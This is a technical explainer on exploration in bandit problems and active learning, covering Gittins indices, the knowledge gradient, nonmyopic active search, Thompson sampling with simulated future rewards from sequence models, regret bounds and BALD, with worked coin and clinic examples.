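With N rounds left, a player who tosses coin B first will see either a head or a tail. After a head, the player keeps tossing and earns N in total. After a tail, the player has earned nothing in the first round and takes the sure payment in the other N − 1 rounds. The expected total is

N/2 + p(N − 1)/2

A player who never tosses earns pN. Tossing is better when N + p(N − 1) is greater than 2pN, which simplifies to

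p < N/(N + 1)

The threshold is 0.5 for one round, 0.67 for two and 0.91 for ten. With ten rounds and a sure payment of 0.8, for example, the first toss has an expected reward of 0.5, which is 0.3 less than the sure payment. But half of the time the player finds a two-headed coin and earns 0.2 more than the sure payment in each of the nine later rounds. This adds 0.9 on average, so the net expected gain from the first toss is 0.6.

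The advantage of tossing coin B first over never tossing it is [N(1 − p) − p]/2. This grows with N, so a player who tests coin B at all should do it in the first round.

For the fair coin A, the threshold is 0.5 however many rounds are left, since no toss changes the forecast of the next one. A coin with a uniform prior on its chance of heads has a threshold between those of the other two coins. With two rounds left, a head raises its forecast to 2/3 and a tail lowers it to 1/3. For p between 1/3 and 2/3, trying the coin first is therefore worth 1/2 + (1/2)(2/3) + p/2, while taking the sure payment twice is worth 2p. The two are equal at the threshold, p = 5/9, or about 0.56. The thresholds differ even though all three coins have the same forecast for the next toss.

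### The Gittins index

Many problems have no fixed last round. The usual model then multiplies a reward k rounds from now by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. We can interpret γ as the probability that another round will follow, in which case the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − γ).

A sure payment of p in every round is worth p/(1 − γ). Tossing coin B first is worth 1/(1 − γ) if it has two heads and γp/(1 − γ) if it has two tails. The average of these equals p/(1 − γ) when 1 + γp = 2p, so the player is indifferent at

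p = 1/(2 − γ)

For γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.91, the same as for ten rounds. In general, it equals N/(N + 1), where N = 1/(1 − γ). The thresholds match because the advantage of tossing is linear in the number of rounds, so only the expected number matters.

The Gittins index of an uncertain option is the sure payment that makes a player indifferent between the two. For the fair coin, it is 0.5 at every discount factor. For the coin with a uniform prior, it is about 0.70 when γ = 0.9. Calculating that figure requires numerical methods because the player's belief about the coin can keep changing indefinitely.

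*A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023) gives an equivalent definition. Each rule for when to stop playing the option has a ratio, which is the expected discounted reward up to stopping divided by the expected discounted number of rounds. The index is the highest ratio that any stopping rule achieves. For coin B, the best rule is to stop after a tail. The expected discounted reward is then (1/2)/(1 − γ), the expected discounted number of rounds is 1/2 + (1/2)/(1 − γ), and the ratio is again 1/(2 − γ).

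*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) proves that, in problems with several arms, a policy is optimal if and only if it always chooses an arm with the highest index. The player can therefore value each arm separately, by comparing it with a sure payment. Without the theorem, the player would have to plan over every combination of beliefs about the arms. With ten arms and a hundred possible beliefs about each, there are 100¹⁰ combinations.

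In a short proof published in 1992, Richard Weber imagines a casino that charges a fee for each play of an arm. The casino sets the fee at the arm's index, which is the fee at which a player who may stop at any time can just break even on average. For coin B with γ = 0.9, the fee is 0.909. A player who finds two tails loses 0.909 and stops, while one who finds two heads makes 0.091 every round, worth 0.909 in total. If an arm's index later drops below its fee, the casino lowers the fee to match, and it never raises a fee.

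No player can expect to profit in this casino, so the expected rewards of any policy are at most the expected fees. Each arm's sequence of fees never rises and doesn't depend on when the player uses the other arms. Someone who always plays the arm with the highest index therefore pays the highest fees first, which maximizes the discounted total of the fees. This player also breaks even, because they never leave an arm while it is worth more than its fee. Their expected rewards are therefore the largest that any policy could reach.

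The proof assumes that the arms are independent and that each stays unchanged while the player uses others. It also assumes geometric discounting, so postponing an arm doesn't change how the player would weigh its immediate rewards against its later ones. With a fixed last round, an untried arm loses value the longer the player postpones it, as coin B does when N falls.

*Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a counterexample with two rounds and the normal model. Both arms have a noise variance of 1. The belief about the first arm has mean 0 and variance 1, and the belief about the second has variance 1/2. A player who uses indices calculated for two rounds will start with the second arm if the mean of the belief about it is above 0.082, but the best plan starts with that arm only if the mean is above 0.116. The error is small,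 and the two strategies behaved almost identically in the paper's experiments with two arms and few rounds.

### Many arms with the same forecast

A player who sees only forecasts for the next toss cannot calculate any of these thresholds. Wen and colleagues show how the resulting loss grows with the number of coins. Of K coins, K − 1 are known to be fair and one is all-or-nothing, like coin B. The best plan is to toss the all-or-nothing coin first, keep tossing it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to any fair coin.

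The forecast is 1/2 for every coin, so an agent that sees only the forecasts can do no better than pick at random. If it never repeats a coin, it tosses (K − 1)/2 fair coins on average before reaching the all-or-nothing coin, the only informative one. Each of those tosses loses 1/2 in expected reward if that coin has two heads, and nothing if it has two tails. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected loss is (K − 1)/8, or 12.5 for 101 coins.

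An agent that breaks ties by taking the first coin on its list may do far worse. If that coin is fair, the forecast for it stays at 1/2 after every toss, so the agent never tries another.

A joint forecast of two tosses distinguishes the all-or-nothing coin from the others, but the agent must also use the forecast to plan. Even an agent that knows the correct probabilities for every coin is indifferent between them if it maximizes only the next reward. If it plans for two rounds, it can toss the all-or-nothing coin first, then toss it again after a win or switch to a fair coin after a loss. This plan is worth 1/2 + (1/2)(1) + (1/2)(1/2) = 1.25, while two tosses of fair coins are worth 1.

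### Planning one decision ahead

The knowledge gradient is a rule for choosing what to measure that looks only one decision ahead. Powell and Ryzhov (2018), in *Optimal Learning*, describe it for someone who can take a limited number of measurements, such as drug trials or test wells, and must then pick one option. For each option, the chooser imagines measuring it once, updating the estimates and taking the option that then looks best. The knowledge gradient of an option is the expected improvement over choosing now:

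KG = E[highest estimate after the measurement] − highest estimate now

In the normal model, a measurement changes the estimate of an option by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation s = v/√(v + w), the square root of the variance v²/(v + w) from the updating rule. Let d be the distance between the option's estimate and the best of the others. The measurement has value only if it changes which option looks best, so the change must be larger than d and in the right direction. Averaging the excess over d gives

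KG = s [φ(d/s) − (d/s)(1 − Φ(d/s))]

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal quantity is below x.

When the two options look equally good, d is zero and the formula reduces to s × φ(0), or about 0.4s. Suppose a sure option has the same mean as an uncertain one whose forecast has variance v + w = 1. If v is 0.9, s is 0.9 and one measurement is worth 0.36. If v is 0.1, s is 0.1 and one measurement is worth 0.04. Learning the uncertain option's mean exactly would be worth 0.4√v, which is 0.38 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. One measurement therefore provides about 95% of that value when the uncertainty is mostly epistemic, and 32% when it is mostly aleatoric.

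The calculation covers only one decision ahead, but it needs more than a forecast of the next observation. To work out how a result would change the estimate, the chooser must forecast a second observation given the first, which requires a joint forecast of both. In the normal model, s is the covariance between two observations of the option divided by the standard deviation of one. Someone who treated the observations as independent would set the covariance to zero and conclude that measuring has no value.

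The imagined results can also come from a model with no explicit θ. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) includes the knowledge gradient among the methods that can run on simulated future outcomes instead of posterior draws.

An option can be worth measuring even if it doesn't look good. In an example from Powell and Ryzhov, the best of five options has an estimate of 28, and the noise variance is 1. Measuring an option with an estimate of 24 and v = 25 is worth 0.57, while measuring one with an estimate of 26 and v = 9 is worth 0.40.

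The rule also applies when the chooser earns rewards while learning. Suppose a player with N rounds left plans to try coin B once and then stay with whichever option looks better. For p above 1/2, the trial lowers the expected reward in the first round by p − 1/2 and raises it in each later round by (1 − p)/2. The trial is worthwhile when (N − 1)(1 − p)/2 is greater than p − 1/2, which is when p is below the same threshold as before, N/(N + 1). Looking one decision ahead is enough here because one toss removes all uncertainty about coin B.

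The knowledge gradient is, by construction, optimal when only one measurement remains. Powell and Ryzhov add that it is optimal for any number of measurements if there are just two options, and that with enough measurements it always finds the best option. These results assume that the only downside of a measurement is that it uses up one of the measurements available.

### When one decision ahead is too few

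Looking only one decision ahead can lead to the wrong choice even when inspecting an option reveals everything about it. Scully and Terenin illustrate this with three boxes. The player may keep only one. One box is already open and contains 10. Opening either of the others costs 1. The first closed box contains 14 or 0 with equal probability, and the second contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise 0.

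If the player could open only one more box, the first would be the better choice, with an expected gain of (1/2)(4) − 1 = 1 against (1/5)(8) − 1 = 0.6 for the second. But a player who opens one box and finds a 0 can still open the other. Opening the first box, then the second after a 0, is worth 11.3 on average, while the reverse order is worth 11.4.

The Gittins index gives the right order. A closed box's index is the value the player would already need to hold for the expected gain from opening the box to equal its cost. The index is 12 for the first box, since (1/2)(14 − 12) = 1, and 13 for the second, since (1/5)(18 − 13) = 1. The difference between 11.3 and 11.4 is small, but with other sets of boxes, looking one step ahead can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

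Looking one decision ahead also fails when a single measurement is too noisy to change the choice. For example, an option might have an estimate of −1, with v = 1 and w = 25, while a sure alternative is worth 0. The change in the estimate after one measurement has a standard deviation of s = 0.196, so the estimate would have to rise by more than five standard deviations to exceed 0. The same formula gives the value of n measurements of the option if s² is replaced by nv²/(nv + w).

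| Measurements | Expected value of measuring before choosing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.006 |
| 25 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.06 |
| Unlimited | 0.083 |

The second measurement adds more than a thousand times as much value as the first. Each further measurement adds more than the last until about the twelfth, after which each adds less. If every measurement cost 0.0005, someone who looked only one measurement ahead would never start, even though 25 measurements would cost 0.0125 and be worth twice that.

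The value of information does not always have diminishing returns. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, show that it is "eventually concave", meaning that returns diminish once each option has had enough measurements. Before that point, spreading measurements evenly can waste them. Frazier and Powell find that with many identical options, it is often better to ignore some completely. Powell and Ryzhov give an example with 50 options and 50 measurements. Measuring each option once is best if the measurements are accurate, but if they are very noisy, it is better to pick eight options arbitrarily and divide the measurements among those.

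*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) traces the observation to Radner and Stiglitz in 1984. With finitely many actions, each is best for a whole region of beliefs. A small amount of information that leaves the belief in the same region doesn't change the action, so it has no value.

Suppose the choice is between the coin with a uniform prior and a sure 0.7. One head raises the forecast only to 2/3, so a single test toss is worth nothing. Two test tosses have a 1/3 chance of both landing heads, which would raise the forecast to 3/4, or 0.05 above the sure option. They are therefore worth (1/3)(0.05), or about 0.017, for each later round.

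Powell and Ryzhov describe a remedy that keeps most of the knowledge gradient's simplicity. For each option, it finds the number of repeated measurements that gives the highest average value per measurement, then ranks the options by that average. In the table's example, the average is highest at about 26 measurements, where it is 0.001. The remedy assumes that at least that many measurements are available.

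### Searching for rare items

The goal of active search is to find as many members of a rare class (targets) as possible with a limited number of checks. Investigators looking for fraudulent transactions and chemists screening compounds for a new drug both have this problem. A check scores 1 if the item is a target and 0 otherwise, and its result also changes the probabilities for similar items. The greedy policy always checks the item most likely to be a target, which is optimal only for the last check.

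*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with three items and two checks. Two of the items are either both targets, with probability ε, or both non-targets. The third is independent and is a target with a higher probability, δ. The greedy policy checks the third item and then one of the pair, and finds δ + ε targets on average. The better plan starts with one of the pair. If it is a target, the searcher checks the other one, and if not, the third item. This finds 2ε + (1 − ε)δ targets on average, which is ε(1 − δ) more than the greedy policy. With ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.4, the greedy policy averages 0.7 targets and the better plan 0.88.

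The greedy policy uses the correct model here and updates it correctly after every check. It does worse because it doesn't account for how the first result would affect the second choice. The index theorem doesn't apply, since the items are not independent.

Garnett and colleagues prove that for any two planning depths and any factor, however large, there is a problem in which the deeper policy finds that many times as many targets. Their proof uses clumps of items in which either every item is a target or none is. A policy that looks five checks ahead scores a clump of a hundred items no higher than a clump of five with the same odds, so it chooses small clumps with slightly better odds.

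They also tested planning depth on a network of 38,079 computer science papers linked by citations. The targets were the 2,198 papers from NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Starting from one known target, each policy checked 500 papers. The policies that looked one, two and three steps ahead found 167, 180 and 187 targets on average, while checking at random would have found about 29.

Exact planning soon takes too long to compute. With n unchecked items, looking ℓ steps ahead takes time proportional to (2n)^ℓ, because the planner must consider every item and both results at each step. On the citation network, Garnett and colleagues estimated that choosing a single paper by looking four steps ahead would take about 30,500 years. They reduced this to 745 seconds by discarding papers whose current probability was so low that even the most favourable later results could not make them the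 best choice. But planning 500 checks this way would still take more than four days, and there are usually many more than four checks left to plan for.

Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search*, prove that no polynomial-time policy can guarantee finding any fixed fraction of the number of targets that an optimal policy would find. The proof uses problems in which a small hidden set of items reveals where a large group of targets is, and a polynomial-time policy will almost certainly miss the hidden set.

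They also propose a practical approximation. For each candidate, the policy updates the probabilities under both possible results, then assumes that the searcher will use all the remaining checks at once on the items most likely to be targets. The candidate's score is the expected number of targets found. Since the expected number of targets in a batch is the sum of the items' probabilities, the policy needs joint forecasts only of pairs of items, even when it takes hundreds of later checks into account.

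| Targets found in 500 checks | One step ahead | Two steps ahead | Whole budget, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation network | 141 | 155 | 189 |
| Metallic glasses | 450 | 452 | 466 |
| Drug compounds, first chemical encoding | 289 | 297 | 303 |
| Drug compounds, second chemical encoding | 255 | 261 | 276 |

Jiang and colleagues, using a slightly different version of the citation network from Garnett and colleagues, reported that the new policy found 22% more targets than looking two steps ahead. It was behind for the first 80 checks, while it explored, and then overtook the other policies. With a budget of 900 checks, it had found about 26 targets after the first 100, compared with about 31 when its budget was only 100. As with coin B, it was worth giving up more at the start when more choices would follow.

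The gains on the other datasets were much smaller. For the first chemical encoding, planning for the whole budget found only 5% more active compounds than the greedy policy.

### When greedy choice is nearly optimal

A greedy policy is guaranteed to do well on problems with certain structures. In 2011, Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause described one, which they called adaptive submodularity. It is a form of diminishing returns for choices that depend on earlier results. Whatever the chooser has observed so far, further observations never increase the expected gain from any remaining choice. If expected gains are also never negative, a greedy policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected value of the best policy with the same number of choices.

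To see why, suppose the chooser has made some observations and then follows the best policy for k choices from there. None of the policy's choices has a higher expected gain than the best single choice available now, so together they add at most k times that gain. Each greedy choice therefore closes at least 1/k of the expected gap to the best policy. After k choices, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is below 1/e, or about 37%.

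The condition holds, for example, when a doctor uses error-free tests to rule out as many diagnoses as possible, weighted by their probability. A test can't rule out the same diagnosis twice, so each result leaves fewer diagnoses for the other tests to rule out. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) uses the same condition to bound how far the knowledge gradient can fall short after a limited number of measurements.

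Active search does not satisfy the condition in general. In the three-item example, finding that one of the pair is a target raises the expected gain from checking the other from ε to 1. Because the greedy policy is fast, the theorem of Jiang and colleagues also rules out a guarantee of 63%, or of any other fixed fraction, for active search as a whole. The condition also fails for the coin with a uniform prior and a sure alternative of 0.7, because a test toss is worth nothing at first but has positive value after one head.

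## Choosing between arms by simulating future rewards

Exact planning takes too long in all but small problems. Thompson sampling avoids it by acting on a single draw of θ from the posterior. But many forecasting models, including neural networks that predict the next item in a sequence, have no explicit θ to draw. Mittal and colleagues study a substitute that needs only forecasts of rewards.

### The algorithm

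In each round, the player does the following:

1. For every arm, simulate a reward from the model's forecast given the real rewards so far.
2. Add the simulated reward to that arm's data, forecast again and simulate another, until there are J simulated rewards for each arm.
3. Average each arm's J simulated rewards and pull the arm with the highest average.
4. Keep the real reward and discard all the simulated ones.

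Because each simulated reward affects the next, every simulated toss of coin B matches the first, so the average is always 0 or 1. For coin A, the average is close to 1/2 when J is large. Suppose the alternative is a sure payment of 0.6. With J = 1, the player chooses the toss over the payment half of the time, whether the coin is A or an untested B. With J = 100, the player still tosses an untested coin B half of the time, but tosses coin A only after simulating at least 61 heads, which happens in 1.8% of rounds.

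In the normal model, the average of an arm's J simulated rewards has the same variance as the average of J real ones:

v + w/J

With J = 1, the average is a single draw from the one-step forecast and includes all of the noise. As J grows, the average's variance falls towards v, the variance of a Thompson draw, and the algorithm approaches exact Thompson sampling.

However many rewards J the player simulates, it never looks ahead to work out how a result would change its later choices. Suppose it is offered a sure payment of 0.8 or a toss of an untested coin B. It tosses the coin with probability 1/2 whether ten rounds remain or only one, although the toss is worthwhile with ten rounds left and not with one. The Gittins index, by contrast, depends on how much future play the player expects.

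### Linear regret from one simulated reward

Mittal and colleagues prove that regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, when J = 1. In their example, one arm has normally distributed rewards and the other always pays 0. The player already knows the first arm's mean, μ, so v = 0 and there is nothing to learn. Because μ is negative, the best policy is to choose the second arm every time.

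A single simulated reward from the first arm has mean μ and variance w. It is above 0 with probability Φ(μ/√w), and the player then pulls the wrong arm and loses |μ| on average. The regret is therefore

|μ| × Φ(μ/√w) per round

For μ = −0.5 and w = 1, the expected regret per round is 0.5 × 0.309 = 0.154, or about 154 over 1,000 rounds. The published proof omits the factor |μ|, so its formula gives the expected number of wrong pulls, about 309, instead of the regret, but both grow linearly with the number of rounds.

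Regret stays linear when the player starts out uncertain about the mean. Suppose the belief about θ initially has mean 0 and variance v. Pulling the arm shrinks the belief variance towards zero, but the variance of the simulated average never falls below w/J. The player therefore never stops pulling the arm from time to time, and the estimate converges to the true θ. From then on, the player chooses wrongly with probability Φ(−|θ|√J/√w) and loses |θ| each time. Averaging over the initial belief, using integration by parts, gives a long-run regret per round of

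√(v/2π) × [1 − √(v/(v + w/J))]

This is above zero for every finite J, unless the rewards have no noise. The table gives the regret per 1,000 rounds for w = 1. The figures for an unknown mean are long-run rates and leave out the regret from the initial learning of the mean.

| Simulated rewards (J) | Known mean of −0.5 | Unknown mean, initial v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 117 |
| 10 | 28 | 19 |
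| 100 | 0.0001 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.2 |

The regret falls exponentially as J increases when the mean is known, but only in proportion to 1/J when it is unknown. This is because an unknown mean may be so close to 0 that even an accurate average often has the wrong sign.

The theorem shows a fault in the sampling rule, not that one-step forecasts are useless in this example. A greedy player who compares the means of the two forecasts would take the 0 in every round and have no regret.

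A greedy player can fail to learn which arm is better. If the belief about the first arm has mean −0.1 and variance 1, the player never tries it and loses 0.35 per round on average. The player could still avoid linear regret by pulling the arm about T^(2/3) times at the start and choosing greedily afterwards. After k trials, the expected loss per round from not knowing θ exactly is at most 0.4√(w/k), so the total losses during the trials and after them both grow no faster than T^(2/3). This policy needs only the mean of the one-step forecast, as long as the player updates it after each real reward. Alternatively, a player who knew w could subtract it from the forecast variance to get v, then draw with variance v.

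### The experiment with two arms

Mittal and colleagues compared J = 1 with J = 100 on two arms with normally distributed rewards. The belief about each arm's true mean was centered on 0. For the first arm, the belief and the noise each had a standard deviation of 0.5. For the second, the belief had a standard deviation of 0.9 and the noise 0.1. For each arm, they trained a small transformer to forecast the next reward from earlier ones. They then drew true means from the beliefs 1,000 times and played 100 rounds each time.

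Simulating 100 rewards led to up to 60% less regret than simulating one. Both versions used transformers to forecast rewards and Thompson sampling to choose arms, so the gain came from how many rewards the player simulated before each choice.

After 100 pulls of the first arm, exact updating gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.05, but a draw from the one-step forecast still has a standard deviation of 0.50. Suppose the second arm is better by 0.2 and the player knows both means almost exactly. With J = 1, the noise in the two draws makes the player choose the worse arm 35% of the time. With J = 100, this happens less than once in 10,000 rounds.

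The long-run formula also applies to two uncertain arms if v is the variance of the difference between their means (1.06 here) and w is the sum of their noise variances (0.26 here). With exact forecasts, the lasting regret is then about 4.3 per 100 rounds for J = 1 and 0.05 for J = 100. Both versions also incur regret while they learn which arm is better, including 0.41 on average in the first round, when they can only guess.

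J should be larger when the player will continue for longer. After k pulls of an arm, its posterior variance is about w/k, while the average of J simulated rewards adds noise of variance w/J. The two are equal when J = k, so 100 simulated rewards suit a game of 100 rounds better than one of 10,000. A larger J also takes more computation. Each run required 20,000 simulated rewards with J = 100, compared with 200 with J = 1.

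The transformers in this experiment learned from data with the same distribution as the test data, and they only had to predict numbers. This is easier than the news recommendation task discussed later, where the model must also use text.

### Updating on the simulated rewards

*Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (Min, Maglaras and Moallemi, 2019) proposes an alternative to averaging simulated rewards, for games with a fixed number of rounds. With T rounds left, the player simulates T − 1 rewards for each arm, updates the belief about each arm as if those rewards were real, and pulls the arm with the highest updated estimate.

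In the normal model, J simulated rewards move the estimate just as J real ones would, so the updated estimate has the variance given earlier for repeated measurements:

v²/(v + w/J)

The average therefore varies more than a Thompson draw, and the updated estimate varies less. The table compares two arms whose one-step forecasts both have variance 1.

| Simulated rewards (J) | Average, v = 0.9, w = 0.1 | Updated estimate, v = 0.9, w = 0.1 | Average, v = 0.1, w = 0.9 | Updated estimate, v = 0.1, w = 0.9 |
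|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.901 | 0.899 | 0.109 | 0.092 |
| Unlimited | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

One simulated reward is enough to distinguish the arms if the player updates on it. Like the knowledge gradient, this update requires a joint forecast of two rewards. In the example with a known negative mean, the updated estimate is always μ, so the player never pulls the wrong arm and has no regret.

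Updating on too few simulated rewards can almost stop a player from exploring. The arm from the previous section, with an estimate of −1, v = 1 and w = 25, shows this when the alternative is an arm that always gives 0. Thompson sampling pulls the uncertain arm in 16% of rounds. With one simulated reward, a player who uses the average pulls it in 42% of rounds, and a player who uses the updated estimate pulls it about once in six million. The rule of Min and colleagues avoids this problem by matching J to the number of rounds left. It simulates a single reward only when two rounds remain, and trying such a noisy arm once is then hardly ever worthwhile. In the last round, it simulates nothing and makes the greedy choice, which is optimal, while Thompson sampling still explores. With many rounds left, the rule chooses almost as Thompson sampling does.

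Min and colleagues tested the rule on five arms with the same initial belief (mean 0, variance 1) but noise standard deviations from 0.1 to 10. One reward from the least noisy arm reduces the standard deviation of the belief to about 0.1, while the same reduction takes 10,000 rewards from the noisiest arm. Thompson sampling ignores the noise, so at first it tries all five arms equally often. The new rule had clearly lower regret in games of up to 500 rounds and took about as long to compute.

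### A regret bound for joint forecasts

Wen and colleagues prove a bound on regret for K arms with yes/no rewards. The bound depends on how many outcomes the player forecasts jointly and how accurately. In each round, the player simulates n outcomes for every arm from the joint forecast (so J = n), updates the original prior on those simulated outcomes alone, and draws each arm's chance of success from the updated distribution. The player then pulls the arm with the highest drawn chance. The player doesn't need to add the real data to the update, because the simulated outcomes already reflect it.

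Let ε measure the error of the joint forecast, as the expected amount, in nats, by which its log score falls short of the exact forecast's. If the error is at most ε in every round, then

Regret over T rounds ≤ √(½KT ln K) + KT/√(2n) + T√(2ε)

The proof compares the player with a target arm that is easier to identify than the best arm. The target is defined using n hypothetical extra real outcomes from every arm, which the player does not see. Updating the prior on these outcomes gives a posterior, and the target is the arm with the highest chance of success in one draw from it. Given the extra outcomes, the drawn and true chances are independent draws from this posterior, so the expected squared difference between them is twice the posterior variance for each arm. That variance is at most 1/(4n) on average, because the posterior mean is at least as accurate as the simple average of n yes/no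 outcomes. The expected absolute difference is therefore at most 1/√(2n) per arm. Summing over K arms, the target is worse than the best arm by at most K/√(2n) per round on average.

If the forecasts are exact, the player pulls each arm with exactly the probability that it is the target. The expected loss in each round, compared with pulling the target, is then at most √(K·I/2), where I is the expected information from the round's result about which arm is the target. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) developed this kind of argument, in which the expected loss can be large only in rounds where the player also expects to learn a lot. The total information across all rounds cannot exceed the entropy of the target, which is at most ln K. The bound on the total expected loss is largest when this information is spread evenly over the T rounds, which gives √(½KT ln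 K).

Forecast errors change how likely the player is to pull each arm. Pinsker's inequality limits how far two distributions with similar log scores can differ, so these changes lower the expected reward by at most √(2ε) per round.

With two arms, 1,000 rounds and exact forecasts, the bound takes these values:

| Outcomes forecast jointly for each arm (n) | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,441 |
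| 2 | 1,026 |
| 10 | 474 |
| 100 | 168 |
| 1,000 | 71 |
| 10,000 | 40 |
| Unlimited | 26 |

Regret over 1,000 rounds with rewards of 0 or 1 cannot exceed 1,000, so the bound is uninformative when n is 1 or 2. Picking an arm at random loses at most 500, and the bound improves on this only from n = 9. The regret due to a limited n falls to 26, the same as the unavoidable regret from learning, at about n = 2,900. In general, the two are equal at n = KT/ln K, so forecasts need to be longer when there are more rounds.

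The bound is also sensitive to forecast errors. An error of 0.01 nats adds 141 to it, and an error of half a nat adds 1,000. Some sensitivity to them is unavoidable. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) shows that a constant error in the posterior can make the regret of Thompson sampling linear. Forcing the player to explore occasionally can fix this for some kinds of error but not for others.

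Drawing from the updated prior can take a lot of computation. Wen and colleagues suggest using the average of the simulated outcomes instead, as Mittal and colleagues did, and conjecture that a similar bound holds. For yes/no rewards, the same proof works if the target is the arm with the highest average over the n extra outcomes. When the target is not the best arm, its average is at least as high as the best arm's, so the gap between their true chances of reward is at most the sum of the errors in the two averages. Each arm's expected error is at most 1/(2√n), which gives a limit of K/(2√n) per round, slightly lower than K/√(2n).

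A player who simulates one outcome per arm can lose far less than a bound above 1,000 allows. Suppose the player knows the chances of two coins, which differ by d, simulates one toss of each and breaks ties at random. The player then picks the worse coin with probability (1 − d)/2 and loses d(1 − d)/2 per round on average. This is at most 125 over 1,000 rounds, compared with a bound of 1,026 for the averaging rule.

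### Arms that change over time

Thompson sampling is a good standard to approximate only if the arms stay the same. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, describe a choice between a coin that lands heads 99% of the time and a coin like coin B. A head pays $1. Before each round, the second coin has a 99% chance of being replaced with another untested coin of the same kind. The best policy is always to toss the first coin, which earns an average of 99 cents per round. Thompson sampling draws a two-headed second coin about half of the time and then tosses the second coin, so it earns an average of at most 75 cents per round. Tossing the second coin reveals everything about it, but that information is rarely useful because the coin will probably be replaced before the next round.

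Liu and colleagues propose simulating each arm's future rewards and then computing the expected reward in the current round given that simulated future. If the arms never change, an endless simulated future reveals θ, and the rule is Thompson sampling. In the example, a simulated head on the next toss of the second coin raises the chance of a head now only from 0.5 to 0.505, because the two tosses probably involve different coins. The player therefore always tosses the first coin.

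In an example from *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (Song, Russo and Pacchiano, 2026), the average rewards of the first and second arms in each round are either 0.4 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.4. The two cases are equally likely and independent of other rounds, so nothing the player observes is useful later. Thompson sampling pulls each arm half of the time and averages a reward of 0.325 per round, while always pulling the first arm averages 0.35. The paper proposes a rule that adds a bonus to each arm's expected reward for information about which arms will be best in later rounds. No such information is available here, so the rule always pulls the first arm.

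## Choosing which examples to label when some are noisy

A clinic wants to predict from routine records which patients have a disease, and it can afford a definitive test for only a few of them. Its model gives two untested patients the same 50% chance of having the disease. The clinic has already tested 100 patients with records like the first patient's, and 50 of them had the disease. It has tested nobody like the second patient. Mittal and colleagues use a similar pair to explain how relying on one-step forecasts can waste tests on people whose outcome is inherently unpredictable.

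Suppose 50 of 100 tests in the first group were positive, and nobody in the second group has been tested. With a uniform prior on each group's rate of disease, θ, the next test result gives about forty times as much information about θ in the second group as in the first.

### Uncertainty sampling

The best-known rule for choosing examples, uncertainty sampling, does not account for this difference. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) describes the rule for classifying documents. A person labels the examples that the current model is least sure about, the model trains on the new labels, and the cycle repeats. The rule works with any model that predicts a class and measures how certain that prediction is. Lewis and Gale compare it to training on the examples that a model gets wrong, except that those examples have to be guessed.

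For a yes/no label, the least certain example is the one with a forecast nearest to 50%. With more classes, the rule has several versions. Suppose the forecasts for three possible diagnoses are 50%, 50% and 0% for one patient and 40%, 30% and 30% for another. Margin sampling picks the patient with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely diagnoses, which is the first. Least-confidence sampling picks the patient whose most likely diagnosis has the lowest probability, which is the second. Entropy sampling also picks the second patient, whose forecast has an entropy of 1.57 bits, against 1 bit for the first.

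All these versions use only the one-step forecast, so the clinic's two patients tie. One result in the untested group then moves its forecast from 50% to about 67% or 33%, while one more result in the familiar group moves its forecast only to 50.5% or 49.5%. The familiar group now looks more uncertain, so the rule wrongly favours it, and the clinic keeps testing it for as long as its results stay evenly balanced.

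### Labels on which plausible parameters disagree

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, score each example by the mutual information between its label and θ:

BALD(x) = H(Y | x) − E[H(Y | x, θ)]

BALD stands for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. Its formula is the entropy split, rearranged to give the epistemic part for example x. The score is high when the overall forecast is uncertain but each plausible value of θ gives a confident prediction, and these predictions disagree.

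The table applies the formula to three patients whose forecasts are all 50%. The last column shows how much information one patient's result would provide about the result of another patient with the same θ.

| Possible chances of disease, equally likely | Entropy of forecast (bits) | Expected entropy given θ (bits) | BALD score (bits) | Information about the next similar patient (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
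| 0.5 only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, a positive result raises the probability that θ = 0.75 from 1/2 to 3/4. The forecast for the next similar patient rises only from 50% to 62.5%, so the result helps much less with prediction than its BALD score might suggest.

Earlier researchers chose data using the same mutual information, but calculated it as the expected fall in the posterior's entropy. This requires a new posterior for each possible label of each candidate, so 10,000 candidates with yes/no labels require 20,000 posteriors. Houlsby and colleagues rearranged the calculation to need only the current posterior and the entropies of labels. In practice, the learner can draw several values of θ, or train several models, and compare their forecasts.

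The size of the disagreement between models matters. An older method, query by committee, has several models vote on each label and picks the example with the most evenly split vote. It treats two models that forecast 51% and 49% the same as two that forecast 90% and 10%, because both pairs split the vote evenly. The BALD score is 0.0003 bits for the first pair and 0.53 bits for the second.

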